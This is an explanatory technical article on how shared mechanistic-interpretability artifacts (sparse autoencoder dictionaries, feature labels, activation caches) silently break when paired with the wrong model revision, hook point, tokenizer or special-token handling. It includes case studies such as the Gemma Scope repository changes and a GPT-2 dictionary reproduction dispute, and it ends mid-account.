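# Provenance and compatibility failures in shared interpretability artifacts

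## Shared interpretability artifacts and what they depend on

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network turns its inputs into its outputs. Researchers examine the numbers inside the network, and for language models they often use files that others have made and published. These interpretability artifacts come in three main kinds. A dictionary is a small network that breaks a model's internal state into simpler parts. Feature labels are short descriptions of what each part responds to. An activation cache is a stored copy of the model's internal state for a large body of text.

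Sharing artifacts saves a lot of work. Producing Gemma Scope 2, a set of dictionaries for Google's Gemma 3 language models, took about 110 petabytes of stored data and over a trillion trained parameters, according to Google DeepMind (2025). Anyone can now load one of those dictionaries with a few lines of code. But each artifact describes one language model, its subject model, run in one way. If a user pairs the file with another model, or runs the right model differently, the file often still loads and produces numbers, but the numbers are wrong.

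### From text to activations

A language model takes integers as input, so a tokenizer, a separate program with its own vocabulary, first cuts the text into tokens (words, pieces of words, punctuation marks) and replaces each one with an integer. The model looks up a vector for each token and passes these vectors through a stack of layers, or blocks. Each block has two parts: attention, which lets a token's vector take in information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms each token's vector separately. Both parts add their output to the residual stream, a running total that passes from the first block to the last. The model then converts the final vector into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and these scores give its prediction of the next token.

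An activation is the vector that the model computes at one place in this process for one token. There are many such places, so software names them, and each named place is called a hook point. In TransformerLens, a widely used library for reading and editing activations, the residual stream is named `blocks.6.hook_in` where it enters block 6 and `blocks.6.hook_out` where it leaves. *TransformerBridge Model Structure*, the library's reference page for these names, also gives the shape of the vector at each hook point. A block's input, its output, and the outputs of its attention and MLP all have the same width, which the library calls d_model. For Gemma 2 2B, an earlier Google model, d_model is 2,304.

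### Dictionaries

The single entries of an activation are hard to interpret, because many of them respond to several unrelated things. The likely cause, as Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*, explain, is that models represent more concepts than they have entries, and so spread each concept over a combination of entries. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a dictionary that tries to undo this. It rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions chosen from many. In the notation of McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, it consists of two steps:

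f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

Here x is an activation with n entries. The encoder multiplies it by the matrix W_enc, adds the bias b_enc and applies an activation function σ. The result, f(x), is a list of M strengths, where M is much larger than n and nearly all the strengths are zero. The decoder multiplies each column of W_dec by its strength, sums the results and adds b_dec to get the reconstruction x̂. Each column of W_dec is a direction, called a feature, which users refer to by its index. McDougall and colleagues say "latent" instead, to distinguish the learned direction from the concept it may represent. Their dictionaries have between about 16,000 and a million features.

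Three choices of σ are common:

- ReLU sets negative values to zero and keeps the rest.
- TopK keeps the K largest values and sets the others to zero.
- JumpReLU keeps a value unchanged if it exceeds a threshold, learned separately for each feature, and otherwise sets it to zero.

Suppose the values before σ are −0.4, 0.3, 1.2 and 2.0. ReLU turns them into 0, 0.3, 1.2 and 2.0. JumpReLU with a threshold of 0.5 also removes the 0.3, and TopK with K = 1 leaves only the 2.0. So the same two matrices can give three different readings of one activation, depending on a setting that may not be in the file with the matrices.

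Training pushes x̂ towards x while penalising the number of non-zero strengths. A transcoder has the same two steps, but it takes the input of an MLP and learns to predict the MLP's output, so it depends on two hook points being correct.

### How well a dictionary fits

Papers usually report three measures of a dictionary. L0 is the average number of features with a non-zero strength per token. FVU, the fraction of variance unexplained, compares the dictionary's error with the error of always guessing the mean activation x̄:

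FVU = E‖x − x̂‖² / E‖x − x̄‖²

E is the average over tokens. An FVU of 0 means perfect reconstruction, and an FVU of 1 means the dictionary does no better than the constant guess. A mismatched dictionary can score above 1. To compute spliced loss, the researcher replaces x with x̂ while the model runs and measures how well the model then predicts the next token. McDougall and colleagues report the increase over the model's normal loss.

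FVU doesn't measure whether the missing part mattered to the model, so it can disagree with spliced loss. In Gemma Scope 2, dictionaries for the residual stream had roughly the same FVU as those for attention and MLP outputs, yet splicing in the residual stream dictionaries consistently harmed the model's predictions more. All three measures also depend on the test text. McDougall and colleagues used 2,048 sequences of 1,024 tokens, from the same distribution as the training data, and left out special tokens (padding, start and end of sequence) when averaging. Someone who includes those tokens will get different figures even with the right file and model. These measures also don't settle whether a dictionary is good, and McDougall and colleagues note that researchers have not agreed on a reliable metric of quality.

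### Dashboards and labels

A feature starts out as an index and a direction. To find out what it responds to, someone runs a lot of text through the subject model and the dictionary and collects the passages where the feature is strongest. A dashboard shows these passages on one page with some statistics and, usually, the tokens whose logits the feature's direction raises or lowers most. Anthropic published the early dashboards, and Callum McDougall reproduced them in a tool called SAE Vis, according to *Announcing Neuronpedia platform for accelerating research*. Neuronpedia, a public website, then began hosting them.

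A typical example is feature 92 of a dictionary for the residual stream entering block 6 of GPT-2 Small, an old and much-studied OpenAI model. On its Neuronpedia page, the tokens it promotes most are forms of "date" and "release", and it is active on 0.035% of tokens. The dashboard draws on 24,576 passages of 128 tokens each from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. GPT-3.5 Turbo labeled the feature "keywords related to software releases and updates", and GPT-4o mini labeled it "mention of software release versions". A reader who searches by label may find the feature under one and miss it under the other.

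### Who publishes and uses these files

Gemma Scope 2 came out on 19 December 2025. It covers every layer of Gemma 3 at five sizes, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, in both pretrained and instruction-tuned versions. Its weights came out before its feature labels. In late January, Chanin, Hanna and colleagues (2026) reported in *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight* that more than 64 million of its features had dashboards, with others still to be uploaded.

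Most users load such dictionaries through SAELens, a library for training and running SAEs. Decode Research runs both SAELens and the Neuronpedia website. Neuronpedia relies heavily on SAELens, so a loading error in the library could also appear in the website's dashboards. By autumn 2026 Neuronpedia held more than five terabytes of activations, explanations and metadata for 40 models, with dictionaries from academic groups, individual researchers and companies such as Alibaba and OpenAI.

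TransformerLens supplies the activations. In April, *TransformerLens 3.0* (Larson, 2026) announced a redesign that keeps each model's original code from Hugging Face, the main website for open models. Earlier versions reimplemented every architecture. The library now loads over 9,000 models.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, argue for going back to the model's own neurons as an alternative to dictionaries. In November, Neuronpedia used *The Residual Stream* to announce pages for 8.6 million neurons in nine models. A neuron is part of the subject model, so no separate dictionary can be mismatched with it. But its index still refers to one set of weights, and its label still depends on the texts and explainer used to produce it.

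### The chain of dependence

A statement such as "feature 79 is active here, and it stands for YouTube URLs" depends on all of the following:

1. Model revision: the exact stored version of the weights. A pretrained model and its instruction-tuned version have the same shape but different activations.
2. Tokenizer and prompt format: the tokens that the model actually receives, including special ones such as the beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token. Attention mixes earlier tokens into later ones, so one extra token at the start can change every activation after it.
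3. Model code: the program that runs the weights. The same model name can give different activations after an update, as it does with the changed defaults in TransformerLens 3.0.
4. Hook point: the exact place, down to the side of a normalisation step. Gemma Scope 2's attention dictionaries take the output of the attention heads before the final linear map, and its MLP dictionaries take the MLP output after normalisation.
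5. Scaling: any factor applied to the activation first. McDougall and colleagues trained on activations scaled to a standard size, then adjusted the finished weights so that users can supply raw ones. A dictionary without that adjustment needs scaled inputs.
6. Dictionary weights: the matrices, biases and thresholds, together with the right σ.
7. Dashboard data: the texts that supply the top examples. For this feature they are 238,145 chat prompts on Neuronpedia, of 512 tokens each.
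8. Label: the explainer model and its instructions. Lin and Chanin (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders*, count the wording of the prompt, the data shown and the explainer's settings among the "vibes-based" choices.

An error in one item on this list affects the items below it. A wrong tokenizer corrupts the activations, the strengths and any use of the label, while a poor label doesn't affect the strengths.

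The dictionary's file contains two matrices, two bias vectors and, for JumpReLU, the thresholds. The array shapes give n and M, but nothing in the arrays identifies the subject model, the layer, the scaling or the treatment of special tokens. For a TopK dictionary, even K is missing. Publishers record these facts in file names, configuration files or prose, in varying detail. An older Gemma Scope entry on Neuronpedia lists the hook name, layer, data type and architecture. The page for the YouTube feature, from the newer release, has the path to the dictionary and the notice "No Configuration Found".

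Written descriptions of artifacts can also be wrong. Google's *Gemma Scope 2* page for the instruction-tuned 4B model names the correct model at the top, but further down it describes one folder in the same repository as dictionaries for the pretrained 270M model.

### Loud and silent failures

Anyone who followed that second description would soon notice the problem, because the 270M model has narrower activations and the matrix multiplication would stop with a shape error. Requesting an entry that does not exist (a missing key) also raises an error. The code sample on the same page requests layer 12 from a folder that covers only four layers, which McDougall and colleagues list as 9, 17, 22 and 29 for the 4B model. That request should fail, which is annoying but does not damage anyone's results.

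If the page had named the pretrained 4B model instead, no error would have stopped the user. The pretrained and instruction-tuned versions have activations of equal width, and the multiplication requires only that the widths match. This is a silent incompatibility, in which everything loads and runs but the numbers are wrong. According to the SAELens documentation, SAEs "work on any tensor with the correct input dimension". Its example uses 128 vectors of 2,304 random numbers as placeholder input to a dictionary for Gemma 2 2B. The dictionary still encodes them, and a user could look up a label for any feature that became active.

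Many of the vectors in a transformer have the same width. In GPT-2 Small, which has 12 blocks, the residual stream before, between and after the blocks gives 13 vectors per token, and the attention and MLP outputs give 12 each, for a total of 37 different vectors of width 768. A residual-stream dictionary for the model accepts any of these as input but describes only one. Hook names do not always prevent the mix-up. The TransformerLens hook reference has two entries for `blocks.{i}.attn.hook_out`. One describes it as the residual stream after attention and the other as the output of attention alone, which are different vectors of the same width.

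The output of a mismatched dictionary can look normal too. The encoder compares the activation with every feature, and with many thousands of features, some of the results will usually be high whatever the input. A TopK encoder keeps exactly K strengths even if the input is noise, so L0 always matches the published figure.

There is some evidence that the tools themselves fail silently. Lin (2026), in *Introducing*, presented interp-engine, a program for running models and reading their activations at 34 standard hook points. To check it, Lin's team compared its outputs for more than 50 models with those of other interpretability engines and Hugging Face's own code. The team found "multiple incorrect outputs in other engines" and helped to fix them. The announcement does not give the size of the errors or name the models, so it is hard to know whether the errors affected any published result.

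## Identifying the exact model, dictionary and training data

Most open language models and interpretability artifacts are hosted on Hugging Face in repositories, which are folders of files with a record of every change. Users normally download a repository by name, such as `google/gemma-scope-2b-pt-res`, and get the current version of its main branch. The owner can replace or delete files without changing the name.

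To get the same files every time, the user has to specify a commit hash as the revision. A revision can also be a branch or a tag, but the owner can move either to other files. A commit hash is a string that the version-control software computes from the files and their history, so changing a file produces a new hash. Some publishers record the hash. *ICA Lens for google/gemma-2-2b*, the card for another kind of decomposition of Gemma 2's activations, lists one hash for the model and one for the dataset. Neuronpedia's pages for Gemma Scope, Google's dictionaries for Gemma 2, give each dictionary's folder but no hash.

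### Pythia, renamed and retrained

The research group EleutherAI built the Pythia family of language models for interpretability work. It renamed every model in January 2023, according to the model card *Pythia-70M*. The new names give the total number of parameters, so 19M became 70M and 13B became 12B. The change makes old papers confusing to read but is fairly harmless in code. No old size matches a new one, so code that uses an outdated name can't load a model of a different size by mistake.

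The retraining is the bigger problem. EleutherAI found inconsistencies in its training settings and retrained the whole family. A copy of the group's changelog on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, dates the new release to April 3, 2023. The history of EleutherAI's *pythia-1b-v0* (2023) shows that the group added a "v0" tag to the old 1B model on March 29. These dates imply that a name like `pythia-1b` referred to the first set of weights for two or three months and has referred to the second since April 2023.

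EleutherAI lists what changed:

- The 160M, 410M and 1.4B models now use batches of 2 million tokens, where they used 4 million before.
- In the 6.9B and 12B models, the learning rate now falls to a tenth of its maximum. In the first version it fell to zero.
- The new runs use Flash Attention, a faster way to compute attention.
- There are extra checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) from the first 512 training steps.

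The group found no difference in benchmark performance between the two versions, so users can't identify their version from a benchmark score. The sizes are also the same, so a dictionary for the first `pythia-160m` should load on the second without an error. Nobody seems to have measured how badly it would reconstruct the second version's activations.

Even within the current release, a name like "Pythia 70M" covers 308 sets of weights, all with the same shape and tokenizer. EleutherAI trained two models of each size, one on the full Pile (a large collection of English text) and one on a copy without duplicate documents. Each model has 154 checkpoints, stored as branches.

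The example code on the Pythia-70M card loads `pythia-70m-deduped` instead of `pythia-70m`, at step 3,000 of 143,000, when the model had seen about 2% of its training text. The card lists this as the third checkpoint, which was correct before the retraining, but the early checkpoints added since then make it the fourteenth. A reader who copies the code and changes only the prompt will study a barely trained model, and a dictionary for the finished model will still run on its activations.

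### Aliases

Software often accepts short aliases for repository names. TransformerLens long accepted aliases such as `gpt2`, `llama-7b-hf` and `gpt-neo-125M`. A table in the library mapped each alias to a repository, so its meaning depended on the library's version as well as on the repository. Version 3.0 still accepts the aliases but prints a warning, and Larson wrote that the next major version will remove them. Users should write the full name, such as `openai-community/gpt2`, which specifies the owner and repository but not the revision.

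A short description can also fit several dictionaries. Google trained several Gemma Scope dictionaries for each place in the model, with different L0 values. In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) report more than 400 dictionaries in the main release, or over 2,000 if each level of sparsity counts separately. In one revision of Google's *gemma-scope-2b-pt-res*, the repository for the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B, "the layer 11 dictionary with 16,000 features" could refer to any of five numbered folders, with L0 values of 22, 41, 80, 168 and 393.

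Google and SAELens offer the alias "canonical" so that users don't have to choose a dictionary themselves. Google's card for the MLP dictionaries, *gemma-scope-2b-pt-mlp*, defines it as the dictionary with an average L0 closest to 100. The exact mapping is in a file in the SAELens repository, which Google doesn't own. The card links to a specific commit that shows the file as it stood on October 22, 2024, so readers can check what the alias meant then.

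The rule can also pick dictionaries with quite different L0s in different layers. In layer 11 it selects the one with an L0 of 80. In layer 2 the nearest values were 53, 141 and 142, so it selects 141. Someone who loads "canonical" in both layers and counts active features will find many more in layer 2, partly because the alias points to dictionaries with different L0s.

### Duplicates and deletions in Gemma Scope

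The layer 2 dictionaries labelled 141 and 142 are probably the same. Shortly after the release, ArthurConmyGDM's *Update README.md* added a warning to the top of the repository's page: "we have small labelling issues, and some SAEs appear twice in this repo". This was the repository's third change request, so it falls between the first, reach-vb's *Update README.md* (2024), from July 31, 2024, and the fourth, ArthurConmy's *Update README.md* (2024), from August 2.

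The warning doesn't identify the files, but the listing in Google's *gemma-scope-2b-pt-res* shows that the two folders in layer 2 came from separate uploads. Each folder name contains a measured L0, which can easily differ by one when the same dictionary is measured on two samples of text, so the two folders may hold the same dictionary. Layer 11 had a similar pair, 79 and 80, until a Hugging Face employee deleted the 79 without giving a reason in the commit message. Only a comparison of the weights would prove that either pair is a duplicate.

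It is less clear what the "labelling issues" were. They may have been only these slightly different L0 values. A wrong layer or width would be more serious, and only a wrong width would show up in the array shapes.

Google cleaned up its *gemma-scope-2b-pt-res* repository, which had 206 commits by November 2024. About two months earlier, Google staff had deleted folders named "canonical" from most of the layers. A copy of the page saved in September 2024 still shows the warning. Google does not seem to have published a list of the affected files, so it is unclear whether all the errors are gone. There is no record of these errors making a published result wrong.

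A duplicate does little harm to an ordinary user, because both folders give the same strengths. It matters to anyone who treats the folders as separate dictionaries. For instance, someone measuring how many features two dictionaries of similar sparsity share would get 100% from a duplicated pair.

A change to the sister repository for the 9B model, Google's *gemma-scope-9b-pt-res*, could affect more people. Lieberum and colleagues give a learning rate of 7 × 10⁻⁵ for all their training runs, but for several months the repository also held layer 20 dictionaries with other learning rates. According to the commit history, Google removed these around the end of 2024, which changed six of the seven widths in that layer. A researcher who downloaded the folder in October 2024 and a colleague who downloaded it the next spring could have different sets of dictionaries under the same repository name.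 Anyone who knows the hash of an earlier commit should still be able to download the older files.

### What text the dictionary learned from

A dictionary's features depend on the text that its makers ran through the subject model to train the dictionary. If that text contained little computer code, for example, the dictionary will have few features for code. Public descriptions of Gemma Scope's training text conflict.

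Lieberum and colleagues, who trained the Gemma Scope dictionaries, describe the training text as coming from the same distribution as the pretraining data of Gemma 1, Google's earlier model, except for the set for the instruction-tuned model. They don't mention the Pile as training data. But Neuronpedia's page for a layer 12 dictionary, *gemma-2-2b · 12-gemmascope-res-16k*, lists `monology/pile-uncopyrighted`, a version of the Pile, under "Dataset". Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, also write that Google trained these dictionaries on the Pile.

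As far as the published record shows, the statement by Gupte and colleagues is therefore an error, and it affects their experiment. They tested whether a dictionary still works after pruning, which here means setting half of the model's weights to zero. For comparison, they trained new dictionaries on the pruned model and aimed to keep the dataset the same "to ensure fair comparisons". It probably was the same for GPT-2. For Gemma, the old dictionaries were trained on Google's text and the new ones on the Pile, so any difference between them reflects the text as well as the pruning. The paper has no run that separates the two effects, and it's hard to guess how much the text mattered.

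It is harder to tell whether Neuronpedia's page is wrong, because "Dataset" is ambiguous. The page for a Gemma Scope feature in layer 24 has two fields, "Dataset (Dashboard)" and "Dataset", and both list the Pile. On Neuronpedia's page for another publisher's dictionary, the dashboard field lists FineWeb and the other lists OpenWebText. The second field must therefore mean something other than the dashboard text, and the training text is the natural reading. SAELens' *Training SAEs* supports this, since the library's `dataset_path` setting holds the training dataset. If Neuronpedia fills its field from that setting, the Gemma Scope entry is a mistake.

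A tool may have accidentally copied the Pile into the wrong field. Google has not released Gemma 1's pretraining text, so anyone who makes dashboards or runs evaluations needs a public substitute. The Neuronpedia page for layer 12 also lists the Pile as the text for some of its evaluations. If the entry was copied by accident, a reader of the page would have had no reason to doubt it.

### A training method that did not run as described

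In early 2024 Joseph Bloom published twelve dictionaries for GPT-2 Small in *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*. Very few of their features were dead, meaning never active, and Bloom gave much of the credit to ghost gradients, a method he had just learned about from Anthropic.

Dead features are a problem because ordinary training can't revive them. If the value the encoder computes for a feature before ReLU is negative on every token, the feature's strength is always 0. The slope of ReLU is also 0 for negative inputs, so a small change to the feature's encoder weights has no effect on the loss, and training leaves those weights unchanged.

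Ghost gradients add a second loss term for features that have been inactive for many steps (5,000 in Bloom's runs). For these features only, the code replaces the strength with exp(z), which has a positive slope everywhere. It then trains them to fit the part of the activation the rest of the dictionary does not reconstruct.

Bloom's code computed exp(ReLU(z)) instead of exp(z). For a dead feature, z is negative and ReLU(z) is 0, so the result is always exp(0) = 1. With z = −2, the correct formula gives a strength and slope of about 0.14, while the faulty one gives a strength of 1 and a slope of 0. The feature's decoder direction still received updates, but the encoder, which determines whether the feature ever becomes active, received no gradient from the new term.

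Within a day, someone pointed out the bug in Bloom's implementation of ghost gradients. Bloom ran further experiments and found that the dictionaries were "still quite good". He attributed the low number of dead features to the dictionaries' size instead. After he believed ghost gradients were working, he had cut the dictionaries from about 50,000 features to about 25,000, and this hid the bug because smaller dictionaries have fewer dead features anyway. No features were dead from layer 6 onward, but up to 20% were dead in the earliest layers, and Bloom found that a correct implementation could lower the number further.

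The wrong description did not affect the weights, so a user who only wants to read features from them can ignore it. The error matters to someone who compares training methods or tries to make a similar dictionary from the post. Bloom put corrections at the top and edited some passages, but the post still contains a later claim that ghost gradients kept the number of dead features low. The code at the commit he ran is a more reliable description of what he did.

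### Why a feature number belongs to one file

A feature's index is its position in the dictionary's arrays. Swapping features 5 and 900 in every array (their decoder columns, encoder rows, biases and thresholds) leaves the reconstruction x̂ unchanged for every input. Training therefore does not favor one order over another, and the order depends on the random initialization. A second run with a different random seed will number its features differently.

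The two dictionaries differ in their features as well as the order, so a program can't translate all the indices by matching features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained dictionaries that differed only in their seed. Dictionaries with 131,000 features, trained on an MLP of Meta's Llama 3 8B, shared only about 30% of their features. TopK dictionaries depended on the seed more than ReLU dictionaries did.

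In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) varied the amount of training data instead of the seed. They trained dictionaries for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B on 5, 25 and 50 million activations, and compared each with a reference dictionary trained on 500 million. For each comparison, they paired the features of the two dictionaries one to one to maximize total similarity, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings and both cosine similarities were above 0.7 (1 means the same direction).

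| Training activations | Same partner, BatchTopK | Shared, BatchTopK | Same partner, ReLU | Shared, ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 66.6% | 2.2% | 76.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 80.2% | 16.9% | 83.1% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 83.5% | 28.9% | 85.3% | 47.3% |

BatchTopK is a variant of TopK that picks the largest values across a batch of tokens. Even when the BatchTopK dictionary was trained on 50 million activations, fewer than a third of its features had a close match in the reference dictionary. Yet the model predicted nearly as well with that dictionary's reconstructions spliced in as with the reference's, and the gap was only modest after training on 5 million. A good reconstruction score is therefore weak evidence that two dictionaries contain the same features.

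A threshold lower than 0.7 would give higher percentages, but the weaker matches don't look like the same feature in different words. For example, the program matched feature 2782 of the smallest ReLU dictionary with feature 2782 of the reference. The first responds to the word "average" and the mathematics around it, and the second to LaTeX code and mathematical formatting. They probably have the same number because both runs started from the same random weights. Anyone who looked up the label for 2782 in the wrong file would get a plausible but wrong description.

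More data might close the gap. Ghosh and colleagues prove that the features of two such runs converge as the data grows, but only under certain conditions, including that all the best possible dictionaries contain the same features. Nobody knows whether this holds for real models. The instability may also be less serious than it seems. Ghosh and colleagues cite work by Gerasimov and others, who found that the features that change with the seed contribute little to the reconstruction and fall into small groups of dimensions that recur from run to run. On this reading, two dictionaries can describe the same space with different directions.

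That may preserve some general claims about what a model represents, but not a claim about a numbered feature. "Feature 14051 of Gemma Scope, layer 24" could refer to a feature in any of several files. On Neuronpedia, it refers to the one in the folder `layer_24/width_16k/average_l0_73` of Google's 2B residual-stream repository, and a full reference would add the commit hash. If those weights were lost, retraining with the same settings and a different seed might produce a dictionary that reconstructs activations just as well, but its feature 14051 would almost certainly be a different feature.

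## Tokenizers, special tokens and context length

A user who has the right model revision and the right dictionary file can still feed the model the wrong tokens. The model computes activations for any list of token IDs in its vocabulary, so most mistakes at this step raise no error.

### Vocabulary

Tokenizing a large body of text takes time, so researchers often do it once and share the result as a pre-tokenized dataset, which is a file of integers. The integers only make sense with the tokenizer that produced them. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 entries and Meta's Llama 3.1 has about 128,000, so every GPT-2 integer is also a valid Llama integer. Llama 3.1 will run on a GPT-2 file without an error, but it will be processing what amounts to random text. Running GPT-2 on a Llama file usually crashes the program, because the file soon includes an integer too large for GPT-2's vocabulary.

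The names of pre-tokenized datasets often don't identify the tokenizer. AI Safety Foundation's *Pre-Tokenized Dataset from Hugging Face*, a documentation page for an SAE training library, lists eight, and only one has the tokenizer in its name. The names of the others, such as `NeelNanda/pile-tokenized-10b`, include the source text and sometimes the size.

SAELens 3.13.0 added a check that the tokenizer of a pre-tokenized dataset matches the model's, according to Safety's *Sae-lens*, a copy of the project's changelog. The check only works if the dataset's publisher recorded which tokenizer they used. Without that record, the easiest warning sign is the model's own loss, which will be very high on scrambled text, whereas the L0 of a TopK dictionary will look normal.

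Changes to the code around a tokenizer can cause subtler errors, even when the tokenizer itself is right. *Verify tokenization*, from the research institute Ai2, requires developers who change the conversion code for the institute's training data to show that the old and new versions produce identical files, by comparing a hash of each file. A trial on 50,000 examples takes about eight minutes per version.

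### One prompt, three token lists

Even with the right vocabulary, a short prompt can reach the model in several forms. These are three ways to give "Hello world" to Gemma 2:

| Setting | Tokens | Number |
|---|---|---|
| No special tokens | `Hello`, ` world` | 2 |
| BOS added | BOS, `Hello`, ` world` | 3 |
| Chat template | BOS, start-of-turn marker, `user`, newline, `Hello`, ` world`, end-of-turn marker, newline, start-of-turn marker, `model`, newline | 11 |

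A chat template is the fixed pattern of markers around each message in an instruction-tuned model's training data. The word ` world` appears in all three lists, but different tokens come before it, so its activation differs in each. Code that reads the last token gets ` world` from the first two lists and a newline from the third.

A fourth version comes from a common mistake. The template already contains a BOS token, and many tokenizers add another automatically. If a user applies the template to get a string and then tokenizes that string with the default settings, the list starts with two BOS tokens and has 12 entries. This mistake doesn't raise an error, and neither does forgetting the template, which makes an instruction-tuned model treat the prompt as a plain document.

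Defaults also differ between libraries. Hugging Face's tokenizer for GPT-2 adds no BOS token, while TransformerLens has traditionally added one unless the user turns it off. As a result, two people using different libraries can run the same prompt through the same weights and get different activations.

### The first position

In many models the first token has a far larger activation than most others, apparently because of how attention works. In each attention head, a token's weights on itself and earlier tokens must sum to 1, even when none of those tokens is relevant. Many models learn to put the spare weight on the first token, which every later token can attend to and which researchers call an attention sink. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) explains, drawing on earlier work, that early MLPs create the sink by writing very large values into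 a few entries of its activation.

The first token can attend only to itself, so the rest of the text has no effect on its activation. If the first token is always BOS, its activation is the same vector in every sequence, and a dictionary can learn almost nothing from it. But the vector is large, and because training minimizes squared error, it can dominate the total error.

Delisle and Tan calculated the share of variance along the first principal component, the single direction in which activations vary most. They used the middle layer of each model and contexts of up to 128 tokens, and recalculated the direction after leaving out some tokens.

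| Model | All tokens | Without position 0 | Without position 0 and special tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.66% | 3.89% | 3.89% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.59% | 2.85% | 2.85% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, no BOS added | 98.24% | 91.25% | 91.25% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 99.87% | 99.68% | 99.68% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 76.52% | 66.73% | 14.87% |
| Gemma 2 2B, no BOS added | 8.79% | 8.69% | 8.72% |

In GPT-2, a little over 1% of the tokens account for nearly all the variance. Llama shows the same pattern when its input includes a BOS token. Without BOS, Llama's dominant direction still holds 91% of the variance after the first position is excluded, so there must be large activations at later positions. A user who forgets BOS will therefore get large activations at ordinary words. If the dictionary was trained on normal input, its training data contained no such activations. In Gemma, by contrast, the dominant direction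 almost disappears without BOS.

For Gemma with BOS, dropping special tokens helps but dropping position 0 barely does, probably because of padding. Gemma's tokenizer pads short sequences on the left, so in a batch of mixed lengths, position 0 often holds padding and BOS comes later. With a limit of 512 tokens, more sequences need padding, and dropping position 0 left the share unchanged at 70.79%, which fits this explanation. Code that skips position 0 to remove BOS can therefore run without error and still keep most of the BOS activations.

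Many projects leave these activations out when they train a dictionary, so users have to leave them out too. One example is Qwen Scope, a set of dictionaries for Alibaba's Qwen models. Its makers filtered out activations with a large norm (length) but didn't specify the threshold. Delisle and Tan ran one of the layer 7 dictionaries on all tokens and got an FVU of 1.02, which is worse than always guessing the mean. After they removed the 0.8% of activations with the largest norms, the FVU fell to 0.24. With 128 tokens per sequence, that is about one activation per sequence.

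The mistake doesn't always make the score worse. In layer 18 of the same release, a dictionary had an FVU of 0.23 on all tokens and 0.33 after filtering. The unfiltered score looks better only because the dictionary approximately reconstructed the one huge direction. Outside that direction, its reconstruction error was about 21 times the variance.

The model depends on these activations. When Delisle and Tan deleted the first principal component from the middle layer, Llama's loss rose from 2.60 to 4.61 and Qwen's from 2.58 to 8.44. So anyone who computes spliced loss with a dictionary trained without BOS should probably keep the model's real activation at that position. Otherwise, much of the increase in loss may come from a token the dictionary wasn't trained on.

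### Padding, packing and which tokens count

Projects fit documents of different lengths into batches in two main ways. They can cut long documents at a limit and pad short ones with a filler token, or they can pack documents by joining them end to end with a separator and cutting the stream into equal pieces. In a packed sequence, the first token usually comes from the middle of a document. Tokens after a separator also attend to the unrelated document before it, unless the code prevents this.

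In *Llama Scope*, He, Shu and colleagues (2024) truncated each document to 1,024 tokens, added a BOS token at the start, and excluded the BOS and end-of-text activations from training. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) describes the same procedure but also excludes padding.

Two 2026 papers that trained TopK dictionaries on Pythia-70M prepared their token sequences differently. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) skipped documents under 16 characters, put an end-of-text token after each of the others, and packed them into sequences of 2,048 tokens. It dropped the first position, so each sequence gave 2,047 activations. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) cut or padded each sequence to 128 tokens and kept every position, which by its formula includes the first token and any padding. Both procedures are clear enough to copy,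 but the two papers' reconstruction scores are not comparable.

Delisle and Tan show how much such choices matter for a single dictionary. They evaluated a published one for layer 6 of Pythia-160M in several ways:

| Context | Tokens counted | FVU |
|---|---|---|
| 128 tokens | All | 0.024 |
| 128 tokens | Without the first | 0.040 |
| 512 tokens | All | 0.063 |
| 512 tokens | Without the first | 0.086 |
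| 2,049 tokens, packed | All | 0.119 |
| 2,049 tokens, packed | Without separators | 0.122 |

The highest figure is five times the lowest, but the dictionary did not get worse at longer lengths. Its error outside the dominant direction fell slightly, from 0.194 at 128 tokens to 0.178 at 2,049. The figures vary with length because short contexts contain more first positions per thousand tokens, and these positions have enormous variance and are reconstructed well. Leaving out a few tokens is enough to affect the result, as in the last row, which excludes only 22 separators from 100,000 tokens.

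Someone who gets 0.119 where the publisher reported 0.024 might reasonably suspect a wrong file. A broken setup could also look correct if the test text has many short sequences, which is more worrying.

### Why Sam Marks could not reproduce the GPT-2 results

The best documented failure of this kind involves the same twelve GPT-2 Small dictionaries that had the ghost gradient bug. Joseph Bloom released them in February 2024 with *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*, whose table listed losses between 3.32 and 3.57 with the dictionaries spliced in, compared with about 3.3 for the unmodified model. Sam Marks tested layers 1 and 7 with his own code and found much higher losses.

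| Layer | Bloom | Marks, first test | Marks, on OpenWebText |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.33 | 5.95 | 6.45 |
| 7 | 3.45 | 4.29 | 4.38 |

The model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 3.6% at a loss of 3.33 and about 0.3% at a loss of 5.95. Marks's L0 figures roughly agreed with Bloom's, so the dictionaries seemed to be receiving more or less the right input. Marks gave 50/50 odds on whose code had the bug.

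He first guessed that the cause was padding tokens, which are easy to predict and would make the average loss too low if Bloom's code counted them. Bloom answered that he used hardly any padding. Bloom suspected that he had taken the reported losses from one small, noisy batch at the end of training, and he recalculated them on more data, but they stayed low.

Bloom then suggested that Marks was reading the wrong activations. The dictionaries describe the residual stream as it enters a block, so "layer 1" means the state after one block, and it is easy to be off by one. But Marks had already checked that his activations matched those from TransformerLens. Bloom also wondered about the dataset, so Marks switched to OpenWebText, which Bloom had trained on, and the spliced losses got slightly worse.

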